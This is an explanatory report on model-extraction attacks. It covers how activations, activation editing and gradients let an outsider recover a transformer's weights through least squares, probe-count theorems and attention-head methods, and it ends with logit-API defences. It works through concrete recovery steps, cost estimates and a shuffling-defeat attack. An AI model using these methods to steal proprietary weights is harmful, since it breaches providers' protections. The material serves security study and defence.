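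A complete transformer is not piecewise linear, even if its MLPs use ReLU, because attention multiplies functions of the hidden states together and normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the whole hidden state. Measurements of its curvature would mix the effects of every layer. Recent theory covers parts of the problem. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) recovers attention weights from chosen real-valued inputs in a simplified setting, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends this to several attention heads. Neither these papers nor the work on MLPs separates the layers of a full language model.

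Scale is still almost as much of an obstacle as before. Attacks have progressed from three hidden layers to eight, but the network of Shen and colleagues in the table has about 55,000 weights, and a small language model with 7 billion has more than 100,000 times as many. Rounding errors also build up from layer to layer, and Liu and colleagues name them as the main limit on their complete attack. Wider networks take more work to attack, but fewer of the candidate neurons found in a layer belong to deeper layers. In the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer, only 3 of 189 candidates did.

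All the methods above need inputs that differ by a tiny, known amount in a chosen direction. A user of a language model can still only replace one token with another, which swaps one fixed vector for another with nothing in between. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, but the user doesn't know which hidden states they produce and can't choose two that lie a small step apart.

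The attacks on transformer MLPs avoid this problem by assuming direct access to the MLP. Hasan and Vassilev feed chosen vectors straight into it and read what comes out. Shi and Fu do the same, and wrote in August 2026 that obtaining those responses from a model's final outputs "remains unsolved". For production models, the output matrix still appears to be the limit of what attackers can recover, and the most advanced attacks on transformer layers depend on access that an ordinary API doesn't give.

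## How much more do activations reveal than logits?

A user who sees only logits recovers the output matrix as W·G, because they know neither factor in the product W h. If the service also returned the final hidden state h, they could solve for W.

In the four-token model, the rows of W are (2, −1), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (2, 0, 1, 1), which are the first column of W. The hidden state (1, 1) gives (1, 3, 2, 1), which is the sum of the two columns. Subtracting the first column leaves the second, (−1, 3, 1, 0). A user who sees the hidden states and logits at these two token positions can therefore recover all eight entries of W. Before, the same two logit vectors gave only W·G, where the columns of G were the two hidden states. A user who can read the hidden states knows G and can multiply W·G by its inverse to get W.

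For a real model, let the columns of H be the final hidden states at n token positions, and the columns of Z the logits at the same positions, so that Z = W H. With d linearly independent hidden states, W = Z H⁻¹. With more than d positions, the user looks for the W that makes the sum of the squared differences between W H and Z as small as possible. This is ordinary least squares, the usual method of fitting a line to data, and the solution is

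W = Z Hᵀ(H Hᵀ)⁻¹.

The extra positions help average out rounding errors. Recovering each row of W is a separate problem with d unknowns, much like the logistic regression that Tramèr and colleagues solved in 2016. The user can't choose h, but reading it is enough if the hidden states point in varied enough directions.

With activations, about 4,096 positions are enough to recover W in a model of width 4,096, and one long prompt can supply them. From logits alone, recovering W even up to a rotation takes 8.4 million outputs.

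Even with the hidden states, a user may not recover W exactly. If the service returns logprobs instead of logits, the user can't tell whether the same vector has been added to every row of W. If it returns the hidden state from before the last normalization step, the user can normalize it themselves but will recover W with the learned scales merged into it. Least squares also gives poor estimates of W along directions in which the hidden states barely vary. In GPT-2 Small, these would include the 11 directions that Carlini and colleagues missed because of rounding, though those directions hardly affect the logits.

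### Classifiers built on a public model

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) applies this calculation to text classifiers whose services return no activations. Developers often make a classifier by taking a public language model, the encoder, and adding one private layer that turns its final hidden state into a score for each category. An outsider who knows which encoder the developer used can run it themselves to calculate the hidden state for any text, then send the same text to the service to get the scores. The private layer has d weights and one constant for each category, so d + 1 texts are enough in theory to recover it.

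One of the encoders was BERT-base, with a width of 768. The core of the attack was 20 lines of code. When the developer had trained only the added layer, 769 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on every test sentence in a task with two labels, positive and negative. A task with three labels took 1,536 queries. These tests compared the two classifiers' labels, not their weights, but the accompanying proof shows that exact hidden states determine the private layer, apart from the usual shared row when the service returns log probabilities.

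Developers can also retrain the encoder along with the new layer, which leaves the outsider with only approximate hidden states. With these approximations, the copies of the BERT-base classifiers agreed with the originals on 83 percent of inputs in the two-category task and 44 percent in the three-category task, where guessing would give about 33 percent. Increasing the number of queries beyond about twice the width helped little. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues got better results by first training an imitation of the whole classifier on the service's answers, then solving for the last layer again using the imitation's hidden states. With several thousand queries or more, this was more accurate than plain imitation in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, though the gains were at most a few percentage points.

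Retraining protects the private layer only because the outsider has to calculate the hidden states from the wrong encoder. A service that returned its own hidden states would remove that protection.

The user also doesn't need unusual queries. In the tests with retrained encoders, ordinary sentences from the task generally gave better copies than random strings did, at least for classifying ordinary sentences. Least squares needs only inputs that the user can see, while the attacks on ReLU networks need inputs a tiny step apart.

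### Solving a transformer one matrix at a time

The same calculation works for any matrix inside the model if the user can see both its input and output vectors. Each token position gives one linear equation for every row of the matrix. A row has as many unknowns as the input has entries, plus one if the layer adds a constant, so about that many positions determine the whole matrix. Every position passes through all the layers, so the user can reuse the same prompts for every layer.

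A transformer layer contains six or seven such matrices. Attention normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by three matrices, which produce a query, a key and a value for each position. It splits these into shorter vectors, one set for each attention head. Within a head, the dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix combines the outputs of all the heads into the vector that attention adds to the hidden state. The MLP has two matrices, or three if it is gated.

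| Matrix | Input the user must know | Output the user must know | Positions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | Normalized hidden state before attention | Queries, keys and values | d |
| Attention output | Outputs of all heads | Vector that attention adds | Usually d |
| First MLP matrix, and the gate if there is one | Normalized hidden state before the MLP | Neurons' values before the nonlinear function | d |
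| Second MLP matrix | Neurons' values after the nonlinear function | Vector that the MLP adds | Number of neurons, often about 4d |
| Output matrix | Final hidden state | Logits | d |

The service doesn't have to return everything in the table, because the user can calculate some of it. They can normalize a hidden state themselves. The vector that attention adds is the difference between the hidden states before and after attention, and the same goes for the MLP. From the queries, keys and values, they can work out the heads' outputs, and from the neurons' values before the nonlinear function, they can work out the values after it. A service therefore exposes every matrix in a layer if it returns

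- the hidden state before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP,
- the queries, keys and values, and
- the neurons' values before the nonlinear function.

If any of these is missing, part of the layer may become a nonlinear problem again. A very small MLP shows the difference. Suppose the hidden state is a single number x and the MLP adds

y = 3 · SiLU(2x) + 5 · SiLU(−x).

At x = 1, the two neurons' values before SiLU are 2 and −1, so a user who sees them can read off the first matrix. After SiLU, the values are 1.762 and −0.269, and y is 3.940. At x = −1, they are −0.238 and 0.731, and y is 2.940. Calling the output weights a and b, the user has

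1.762a − 0.269b = 3.940 and −0.238a + 0.731b = 2.940,

which gives a = 3 and b = 5.

A user who sees only x and y has to solve for four unknowns, two of them inside SiLU. Four positions would give four equations, but no standard formula solves them. The user would have to start from a guess and improve it step by step, and might end up with the wrong weights.

An intermediate case is a service that returns the neurons' values only after the nonlinear function. The second matrix is still easy to recover, but to find the first, the user has to invert SiLU, and a negative output can come from two different inputs. For example, −0.238 could come from −2 or about −0.74. Positive outputs are unambiguous, since SiLU is positive only for positive inputs and rises steadily there. The user can therefore recover a neuron's weights from the positions where its value is positive, if there are enough of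 them. The same method works for GELU and ReLU. In a gated MLP, the returned value may be the product of SiLU's output and a second weighted sum. The user then sees only the product of two unknown numbers, so neither of the matrices that produce those numbers can be found by simple least squares.

Some symmetries remain if the service returns fewer activations. A user who sees the attention weights but not the queries and keys can recover only the product of the query and key matrices, because multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves every score unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't matter to a thief, who can use any pair with the right product.

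### When only the hidden states between layers are visible

Suppose the service returns one hidden state per layer at each position and nothing from inside the layers. The user then sees each layer's input and output, but not the separate effects of attention and the MLP.

Activations still reveal much more than logits, because they separate the layers. The user can study the fortieth layer without knowing anything about the first 39. Each layer's inputs come from the original model, so mistakes in one layer don't spread to the next, as they do in the attacks on ReLU networks.

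Within a layer, the problem remains nonlinear. The user can train a copy of the layer on the recorded inputs and outputs, but nothing guarantees that training will find the original weights, even up to symmetry. The recent attacks on smooth MLPs don't solve this problem, because Hasan and Vassilev feed chosen vectors directly into the MLP, while a user who can only read hidden states is limited to the vectors that prompts produce. That user would also need the hidden state between attention and the MLP to separate the two.

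### How many inputs are enough?

Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finite Probes Suffice* how many inputs, or probes, are enough to identify a network. They wanted to train programs that predict a network's properties, such as its accuracy, from its responses to probes, and to know how much information those responses contain.

Their first theorem concerns the final outputs of any family of networks whose output is an analytic function of the inputs and parameters, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. Networks that use tanh or SiLU qualify, but ReLU networks do not, because ReLU has a corner at zero. If the networks have q parameters, then for almost every choice of 2q + 1 probes, any two networks that give the same outputs on all the probes compute the same function everywhere. This resembles the rule that n + 1 points determine a polynomial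 of degree n. The factor of 2 appears because comparing two networks involves 2q parameters.

Far fewer probes are enough when the values of every hidden layer are visible. A plain MLP needs at most one more probe than the number of entries in its widest layer, counting the input as a layer. Sarangi and colleagues experimented with a tanh network that had one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. It has 33 parameters and at most four entries per layer, so 67 probes are enough under the first theorem and five under the second.

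The proof of the second theorem is also a method for finding the weights. The user undoes the activation function on each layer's values and then solves for the weights by least squares. For example, if a single neuron computes tanh(wx + b) and returns 0.4621 at x = 0 and 0.9866 at x = 1, undoing tanh gives 0.5 and 2.5, so b is 0.5 and w is 2.

This requires an injective activation function, one that never gives the same output for two different inputs. Tanh is injective, but SiLU and GELU are not. For analytic layers in general, Sarangi and colleagues proved only that q + q_max + 1 probes are enough, where q_max is the number of parameters in the largest layer. In a deep network with layers of equal size, that is about half as many as for final outputs. The injectivity requirement matters less if the service returns values from before the activation function, since the user then doesn't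 have to invert it.

The theorem also assumes exact values. If the service rounded the neuron's two outputs to 0.46 and 0.99, the user would get about 2.15 for w instead of 2, because tanh is nearly flat at 2.5 and inverting it there magnifies the rounding error.

Neither number of probes can be made much smaller and still work for every network of these kinds. Sarangi and colleagues showed that for almost every tanh network with one hidden layer of m neurons, no set of m probes is enough, even when the hidden values are visible. When only the final outputs are visible, they found sine networks for which some ranges of 2q − 2 probes fail.

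In the worst case, no fixed number of final outputs is enough to identify a ReLU network. Given any finite set of probes, three ReLU neurons can produce a spike narrow enough to fit between two of them, and a taller spike in the same place produces the same outputs at every probe. This doesn't contradict the successful attacks on trained ReLU networks, which need not be worst cases. Sarangi and colleagues also proved a weaker guarantee for random probes: with high probability, any ReLU network that agrees with the original on enough of them differs from it on only a small share of inputs. The number of probes in this guarantee grows with q ln q if hidden layers are visible, and is larger by a factor of roughly the number of layers if only final outputs are.

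### Attention from a few short sequences

Attention is harder because the softmax mixes information from different positions. Sarangi and colleagues get around this by starting with single-token sequences. A lone token receives all the attention, so the softmax has no effect and the output depends linearly on the input.

Suppose hidden states are single numbers and an attention layer has one head. The value and output matrices together multiply a number by 3, and the score between two positions is the product of their hidden states times an unknown number s. A sequence that contains only 1 gives an output of 3, whatever s is. The user then sends the sequence 0, 1 and gets an output of 2 at the second position. The 0 contributes nothing to the weighted average, so the weight on the 1 must be 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for the 0. The logarithm of the ratio of two attention weights equals the difference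 between their scores. Here the scores are s and 0, so s = ln 2, or about 0.69.

For a single head of width d, this takes d one-token probes and one probe with d + 1 tokens, if the combined value and output matrix is invertible. With several heads, the user sees only the sum of their outputs, so separating them is harder. Sarangi and colleagues proved that for a stack of attention layers with up to h heads each, d(2h + 1) + 1 probes are enough if the user sees the output of every layer. At a width of 8,192 with 64 heads, that is about 1.06 million short sequences.

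These layers are much simpler than those of a real language model. They have no MLPs, normalization, biases or residual connections (the additions that carry the hidden state from layer to layer), and each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Like the MLP result, the theorem holds for almost every network. It identifies the function that each layer computes, but the user may recover different query and key matrices that have the same effect.

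The theorem also doesn't give a reliable way to find the weights when there are several heads. The proposed procedure fits each layer separately with a nonlinear solver, which may fail to converge to the right answer. In a small experiment with two layers, a width of 4 and two heads, the procedure recovered the function almost exactly from nine probes, fewer than the 21 in the theorem. Recovery from final outputs alone took about 31 probes.

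Earlier work on recovering attention assumed much less access. Each query in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* returns a single number, whereas Sarangi and colleagues' probes return a complete vector for every token at every layer.

In all these theorems, the user chooses probes from a continuous range of real numbers, and "almost every" choice means all but a set with zero volume. The prompts that a language model accepts are separate points in that range and together have zero volume, so the theorems don't guarantee that any of them will work. For the least-squares steps, the user can check directly whether the prompts work, because a matrix is recoverable if enough of the recorded input vectors are linearly independent. The nonlinear steps have no equally simple check.

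### A count for a 70-billion-parameter model

A rough calculation, not taken from these papers, shows how much activations might help with a large model. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. If the service returns one hidden state per layer, each token position yields 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers, while the logits at that position contain at most 8,192 independent numbers.

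Finding 70 billion unknowns generally takes at least 70 billion equations. Dividing by the number of values per position gives

- about 107,000 positions with hidden states, and
- about 8.5 million positions with logits.

With prompts of 1,000 tokens, that is 107 prompts instead of about 8,500. The ratio is 80, the number of layers.

Both figures are lower bounds, because some of the returned numbers may be redundant and the equations may be impossible to solve in practice. Symmetries reduce the number of unknowns only slightly. The first theorem of Sarangi and colleagues would require about 140 billion probes for final outputs, if it applied to such a model. This is far more than 8.5 million, partly because the theorem guarantees success for any analytic network, even one that returns a single number per probe.

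Activations also split the problem into smaller ones, which is a bigger advantage than the factor of 80. Logits from 8.5 million positions would give enough equations in principle, but each equation would involve weights from all 80 layers, combined through nonlinear functions. No known method can solve them, and Khilar writes that one doesn't expect to copy a model with billions of parameters through queries. Hidden states between layers split the problem into 80 separate ones, which are still nonlinear but have fewer than 900 million unknowns each. If the service also returns the values inside the layers, the problem splits further into linear equations for one row of one matrix at a time.

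In that case the user may need even fewer positions, because each one yields many more numbers. The second MLP matrix requires the most. If the MLP has four times as many neurons as the width, this matrix has 32,768 inputs, so about 33,000 positions would be enough. The main step of the calculation takes roughly 32,768³, or 3.5 × 10¹³, operations per layer. A modern graphics processor can do that for all 80 layers in minutes or hours. By contrast, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that finding just the ellipsoid at this width would take about 16,000 years.

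### Has anyone recovered a whole transformer this way?

The closest published result comes from research on private computation. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that use cryptography to hide a customer's text from the provider and the provider's weights from the customer. Nonlinear functions take up 75 to 90 percent of these systems' running time, so some designs let the customer's computer calculate them without encryption. The customer can then see the inputs and outputs of the linear layers.

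The designers of these systems knew that a customer could use this to solve for the weights with linear equations, so they shuffled the entries of each vector into a new random order for every query. Even 100 entries have more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, so a customer can't guess the right one.

Li and colleagues defeated the shuffling by sending the same prompt repeatedly. The cryptographic arithmetic introduces random errors in the last binary digit, about 0.000004 at the usual setting. Two vectors from the same prompt therefore contain almost the same numbers in different orders, and a program can match each number in one vector with the nearest number in the other. At that setting, it matched more than 99 percent of entries correctly. The customer still doesn't know the original order, but once all the vectors are in the same order, least squares gives the weights with their rows and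 columns rearranged. If the order is consistent from one layer to the next, the rearranged model computes the same function.

They tested this on Pythia-70m and GPT-2, and recovered matrices of every type in the layers: the query, key and value matrices, the attention output matrix and both MLP matrices. The attack took 32,768 queries for Pythia and about 49,000 for GPT-2. They estimated that the queries would cost less than a dollar per model at OpenAI's prices.

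The table gives the models' perplexity on text from Wikipedia. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered, then trained for at most six minutes | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The recovered models worked, but noticeably worse than the originals. The brief training closed nearly all of that gap, which is what matters to someone who wants to use the model. The middle row is the better measure of parameter recovery, because the training may have improved performance without moving the weights closer to the original ones.

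The shuffling probably causes some of the error. To match entries, Li and colleagues needed nearly identical vectors, which make linear equations hard to solve accurately. In the four-token example, hidden states of (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) would still determine W, but to find the second column, the user would have to multiply the difference between the two logit vectors by 1,000, which would also multiply any rounding error by 1,000. This problem would be smaller for a user who could read unshuffled activations from varied prompts.

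These models are tiny by current standards. The version of GPT-2 they used has about 124 million parameters, compared with 70 billion in the example above. Li and colleagues report that accuracy falls as models get larger, and nobody appears to have published a full recovery of a transformer with billions of parameters from its activations.

That may have more to do with access than with difficulty. Most people who can read every activation of a large model today already have its weights, because they work for the developer or the developer has published the weights, so they have little reason to recover them. Researchers could test the method on an open model by hiding the weights from the recovery program, then comparing the recovered weights with the real ones. This would show how much accuracy is lost when a large model's activations have only 16 or 8 bits each, which can't be calculated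 from the equations alone.

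## What changes when users can edit activations or request gradients?

A user who can only read activations sees how a layer responds to the hidden states that prompts produce. Interpretability researchers also edit hidden states, replacing one with a state from another prompt or adding a vector to it, to see how the output changes. They also request gradients, which show how strongly an output depends on each internal value. Both kinds of access make weights easier to recover, including some that a user who could only read activations would have to solve a nonlinear problem to find.

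### Feeding a layer any vector

In the four-token model, a user who replaces the final hidden state with (1, 0) gets the first column of W, (2, 0, 1, 1), as the logits. Replacing it with (0, 1) gives the second column, (−1, 3, 1, 0), without any subtraction. A user who can only add vectors to the hidden state can also recover these columns without knowing that state, because adding (1, 0) always changes the logits by (2, 0, 1, 1).

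A user who can read final hidden states can already solve for W, so editing them mainly improves accuracy. The user can make large changes to the hidden state in directions where prompts barely change it, such as the 11 directions that rounding hides in GPT-2 Small.

Editing helps more inside the layers. In the small MLP y = 3 · SiLU(2x) + 5 · SiLU(−x), a user who sees only x and y has to find four unknown weights at once. A user who can also overwrite the two neurons' values after SiLU can find the weights one at a time, without reading either neuron's value. Setting the neurons to 1 and 0 gives y = 3, the first output weight, and setting them to 0 and 1 gives y = 5, the second. To find the first neuron's input weight, the user holds the second neuron at 0 and sets x to 1, which gives y = 3 · SiLU(2) = 5.285. Dividing by 3 gives 1.762, which SiLU produces only for an input of 2, so the weight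 is 2. Holding the first neuron at 0 and setting x to −1 gives the second neuron's input weight in the same way.

If the service allows edits only to an MLP's input, the user can't switch off single neurons but can still choose every vector the MLP receives. If the service also returns the MLP's output, the user has the direct access that Hasan and Vassilev, and Shi and Fu, assumed in their attacks on transformer MLPs.

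Editing activations also removes two obstacles that Jagielski and colleagues listed when explaining why their attack on ReLU networks stopped at two layers. The user can now set a deeper neuron's inputs directly, and errors in recovering earlier layers no longer carry over to later ones.

How much a user controls depends on where they make the edit. *Scaffold Then Internalize* (2026), a paper on image-generating transformers, reports that overwriting a layer's entire output ruined the images because it discarded everything the earlier layers had computed. This helps someone recovering weights, because the next layer then depends only on the vector they chose. But most layers start with a normalization step. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) and (30, 40) into the same vector, so a user who edits the hidden state before this step controls only its direction.

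### Slopes from small edits, or from gradients

Suppose a layer computes y₁ = 4x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = −2x₁ + 3x₂. At x = (1, 1), the outputs are 5 and 1. If the user raises x₁ by 0.1, the outputs become 5.4 and 0.8. Dividing the changes by 0.1 gives slopes of 4 and −2, the two weights on x₁. Raising x₂ by 0.1 instead gives 5.1 and 1.3, so the weights on x₂ are 1 and 3. This method is called finite differences, and for a linear layer, the matrix of slopes is the weight matrix.

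Gradients give the slopes directly. The gradient of y₁ with respect to the inputs is (4, 1), the first row of the weight matrix, and the gradient of y₂ is (−2, 3), the second row. If the service returns a single number per query, one gradient replaces d + 1 queries. Gradients save fewer queries if the service returns the layer's whole output, because each small edit then reveals a full column of slopes. Gradients also avoid subtracting two nearly equal outputs, a step that magnifies rounding errors.

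The gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final hidden state is that token's row of W. The gradient of its logprob is that row minus the average of all rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Subtracting one token's logprob gradient from another's at the same position cancels the average and leaves the difference between their rows.

The gradient of a logit with respect to an early hidden state is harder to use because it combines the gradients of every layer in between. To isolate one layer, the user needs the gradients of that layer's outputs with respect to its own inputs. If the layer is nonlinear, these gradients vary with the input, so they aren't the weights themselves, but the user can work out the weights from how the gradients change.

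### Recovering a ReLU network from its gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem because companies were under pressure to explain their models' decisions. A common explanation for an image classifier is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the result. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. If a linear model computes w · x, a single such gradient is w.

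Their main theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons and no biases. The gradient stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, then changes by that neuron's input weights times its output weight. The earlier two-input example, f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂), has a bias but behaves the same way. Near (0, 1), its gradient is (5, 5) on one side of the first neuron's boundary and (11, 2) on the other. The difference is (6, −3), or 3 · (2, −1). Two gradients therefore give both of the neuron's input weights, scaled by its output weight, including their relative signs. Finite differences needed seven outputs to recover the same information.

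Milli and colleagues find the jumps by moving the input along a random line, on which every neuron switches exactly once, and running a binary search for each switch. To learn on which side of its switch each neuron is active, they write the network as a sum of both possible versions of every neuron, with unknown coefficients, and solve for the coefficients from the outputs at 2h suitable inputs.

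The whole procedure takes a number of queries proportional to h log h, regardless of how many inputs the network has. This is close to the minimum, because a network with d inputs has dh + h weights and each gradient contains d numbers, so at least about h gradients are needed. If each query returned only the network's single output number, the minimum would be proportional to dh.

The proof requires the neurons' input weight vectors to be linearly independent, so there can't be more neurons than input dimensions. Language models' MLPs often have about four times as many neurons as input dimensions, so the theorem wouldn't cover them even if they used ReLU.

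Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients as well as their outputs. A copy of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95 percent accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000. With two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. These experiments measured how well the copies classified images, not how close their weights were to the originals'.

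*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use model explanations, describes gradients as a high-bandwidth channel even when the parameters stay secret. It also covers MEGEX, which uses gradients to train a copy without any of the original model's data. But according to the survey, the attacks need large query budgets, so not every service that returns gradients is easy to exploit.

### Replacing gradients with finite differences

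Milli and colleagues showed in an appendix that their algorithm doesn't need gradients. A user can estimate each gradient by slightly changing each of the d inputs, which raises the number of queries to about dh log h.

The following year, Jagielski and colleagues turned this idea into a practical attack that used only 64-bit logits. They also replaced most of the binary search with a calculation. If a line of inputs contains only one switch, the output follows one straight line before the switch and another after it, so the user can find the switch by calculating where those two lines cross.

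The attack took about 150,000 queries for a network with 12,500 parameters and 1.2 million for one with 100,000, or roughly 12 queries per parameter. The copy of the larger network differed from the original on only 2 of 10,000 test images. About one slope estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong. A single wrong weight also made the neuron's calculated bias wrong, which affected every later calculation with that neuron. For larger networks, the researchers corrected these errors by training the biases and the last layer while keeping the recovered first-layer weights fixed.

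For small ReLU networks, gradients reduce the number of queries needed to recover the parameters, but they aren't essential if the user can choose any real-valued input and the outputs are precise. Users who can edit activations but can't request gradients could still measure slopes, though rounding would limit the accuracy.

### Learning one attention head

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, published in January 2026, studies the case where a user can send a single attention head any sequence of real vectors and gets back one number, computed at the last position. The unknowns are a d-by-d matrix A, which combines the query and key matrices and gives the attention scores, and a vector v, which converts each token into the value that the head averages.

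Like the method of Sarangi and colleagues, this one starts with d one-token sequences, which reveal v. Suppose d = 2 and v = (3, 1). To find the entry in the first row and second column of A, the user sends the tokens (1, 1) and (0, 1). Their scores differ by that entry, and their values are 4 and 1. If the head returns 3.25, the first token must get three times as much attention as the second, so the entry is ln 3, or about 1.10.

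Each two-token query gives one entry of A, so the user needs d + d² queries in total, or about 16.8 million at a width of 4,096. In practice, A usually has a much lower rank than d because heads use short query and key vectors, often with 128 entries. If A has rank r, a randomized version of the method needs only O(rd) queries.

If v is zero, the head always returns zero, so the user can't recover A. Otherwise, the user can recover only A, not the separate query and key matrices.

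The method also tolerates small errors, but the proof allows less error as the width grows. Suppose the width is 4,096, A has a norm of 10, and the smallest nonzero entry of v is 0.01. To guarantee an estimate of A within 1 percent of its norm, the proof requires outputs accurate to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. That accuracy is sufficient, and a real attack might work with less, but 16-bit numbers are far less precise than this.

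A user may still be able to recover an attention head's parameters when an MLP follows it. Reversing the sign of every token vector leaves the attention scores unchanged, because each score multiplies two token vectors, but it reverses the sign of the MLP's input. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, subtracting the MLP's output after the reversal from its original output removes the nonlinearity and leaves an ordinary attention measurement. SiLU and GELU satisfy the same identity, but the subtraction doesn't remove the nonlinearity from the gated MLPs in many recent language models.

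### Separating several heads

A user who sees only the sum of several heads' outputs can't always separate the heads. Two heads with the same score matrix distribute their attention identically, so their summed output depends only on the sum of their value vectors. For example, value vectors of (3, 0) and (0, 1) give the same summed output as (1, 1) and (2, 0).

*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, from August 2026, therefore treats heads with the same score matrix as one. It separates the others by repeating a token. The user sends one unusual token followed by m copies of another, and subtracts the output for the copied token alone. Each head then contributes

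c · r / (m + r),

where c is the difference between the two tokens' values and r is e raised to the difference between their scores. With one head, results of 2 for m = 1 and 1.5 for m = 2 imply that r = 2 and c = 3. With H heads, the user sees the sum of H such fractions, and 2H different values of m are enough to work out all of them.

This gives the user a list of scores for each pair of tokens, but doesn't show which score belongs to which head. To match them up, the user also tests sums of vectors. Suppose two heads give scores of 2 and 5 for one vector, 1 and 7 for another, and 6 and 9 for their sum. Since 5 + 1 = 6 and 2 + 7 = 9, the 5 and the 1 must come from the same head.

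With exact arithmetic, the method recovers every head's score matrix and value vector, in an arbitrary order, from 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries of at most 2H + 1 tokens. For one layer with 32 heads and a width of 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries of up to 65 tokens.

Precision is a bigger obstacle than the number of queries. With 180-digit numbers, the method recovered every head in all its tests, including models with eight heads and a width of 128. With outputs rounded to 64 bits and a width of only 3, it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs for two heads, 1 of 100 for four heads, and none for eight. Real models have more heads and usually compute with 16 or fewer bits.

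Interpretability researchers often edit activations by setting a head's output to zero to see what the head contributes. A user who can do this to all the heads but one can apply the single-head method to each head in turn. This avoids the fragile separation step and takes about a quarter as many requests to the service. If the service also returns every attention query and key, least squares on about 4,096 token positions works even better.

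### How well editing fits the proofs

The 2026 theorems describe idealized attention layers, and an editing interface would meet only some of their assumptions.

| Assumption | Would an editing interface meet it? |
|---|---|
| The user can enter any real vectors | Yes, within the limits of the number format |
| The user sees the output of attention alone | Yes, if the service returns it or the hidden states before and after attention |
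| No normalization before attention | Only if the user can make edits after that step |
| Scores don't depend on a token's position | Not in most current models |
| Outputs are exact | No |

Most current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so copies of the same token would receive different scores and the formula for separating heads would no longer hold. The two-token method is probably easier to adapt because the rotations are fixed and follow a standard formula.

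Editing also makes the theorems of Sarangi and colleagues more relevant, because it lets users supply real-valued inputs that they can't supply through prompts. Sarangi and colleagues proved that, for stacked attention layers, the suitable inputs include an open region. A user who can edit the vectors at the bottom of the model can choose inputs from that region, and small enough rounding errors won't move them out of it.

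### Assembling a network with help from the inside

In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of internal access to try to build complete networks from the fragments that label-only attacks recover, often just the weight ratios of some neurons. They estimated the biases, fitted a new output layer to the original network's labels, searched for the missing signs, and trained the remaining weights while holding the recovered ones nearly constant.

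To get the fragments, they used a program that had access to much more than labels. It read

- the gaps between logits, to detect where the label changes,
- exact gradients, to locate those points precisely,
- hidden activations, to sort the points by neuron, and
- true weights, to reach deeper layers, check candidate neurons and determine signs.

They disclose all this and call the result assisted extraction, not a label-only attack.

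The logit gaps made a large difference. In a ReLU network with 256 hidden neurons, the program recovered weight ratios for 142 neurons with the gaps and 24 without them. In a similar network with Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of a flat part, it recovered them for 231 neurons with the gaps and 88 without. The runs used different random searches, so part of each difference may be chance. Biswas and colleagues give no comparable figures for gradients or hidden activations, so it is unclear how much those help.

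The finished networks often behaved like the originals even when their weights were wrong. Across 24 runs on small artificial tasks, the program got 69 percent of signs right when it could use the true weights to determine them, and 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing, when it could not. The finished networks gave the same label as the originals on 99.7 percent of test inputs, on average. Fitting the output layer explains much of this agreement. In one network, that step alone raised agreement from 14 to 100 percent, and a copy trained only on labels also reached 100 percent.

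On CIFAR-10, the program recovered weight ratios for 807 of 832 neurons in the Leaky ReLU network, but the finished copy agreed with the original on only 58 percent of images, compared with 53 percent for a copy trained without the recovered weights. The count of 807 is also inflated, because the program decided which candidates to accept by comparing them with the true weights.

These experiments don't show what someone could do with activations and gradients alone, because the program also needed the true weights of earlier layers, which no provider that wanted to protect its weights would return to users. It needed them partly to calculate each deeper layer's input. A user who could edit activations would already know that input, having chosen it.

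## Which defences hold for an API that returns logits?

Even without activations or gradients, an attacker can use an API's logits to recover the model's width and W·G, where W is the output matrix and G is an unknown invertible matrix. The provider can try to stop users from assembling complete logit vectors, or alter the model or its outputs so that complete vectors reveal less.

Providers have mostly restricted the interface, which only helps if the service returns just a few numbers per query. If it returned every logit at every token position, an attacker could find W·G for a model of width 4,096 from one varied prompt of about 5,000 tokens, without using logit bias.

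### Removing logit bias

Removing the logit bias option is the simplest defence. Finlayson and colleagues considered it effective in 2024, because they knew of no way to recover complete outputs without that option.

This defence works because each new prompt adds more unknowns than equations. If the service still returns the top 20 logprobs, they give only 19 equations, because one is used to eliminate the shared constant. Each prompt also has a new final hidden state with d unknown entries, where d is the model's width. At a width of 4,096, each prompt therefore adds 4,077 more unknowns than equations. To have enough equations, the user would have to model the layers that produce the hidden states, which no known method can do from outputs.

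Restricting logit bias hurts developers who use it for legitimate purposes. Carlini and colleagues list several, such as forcing answers into a required format and shifting a model's output to mimic fine-tuning.

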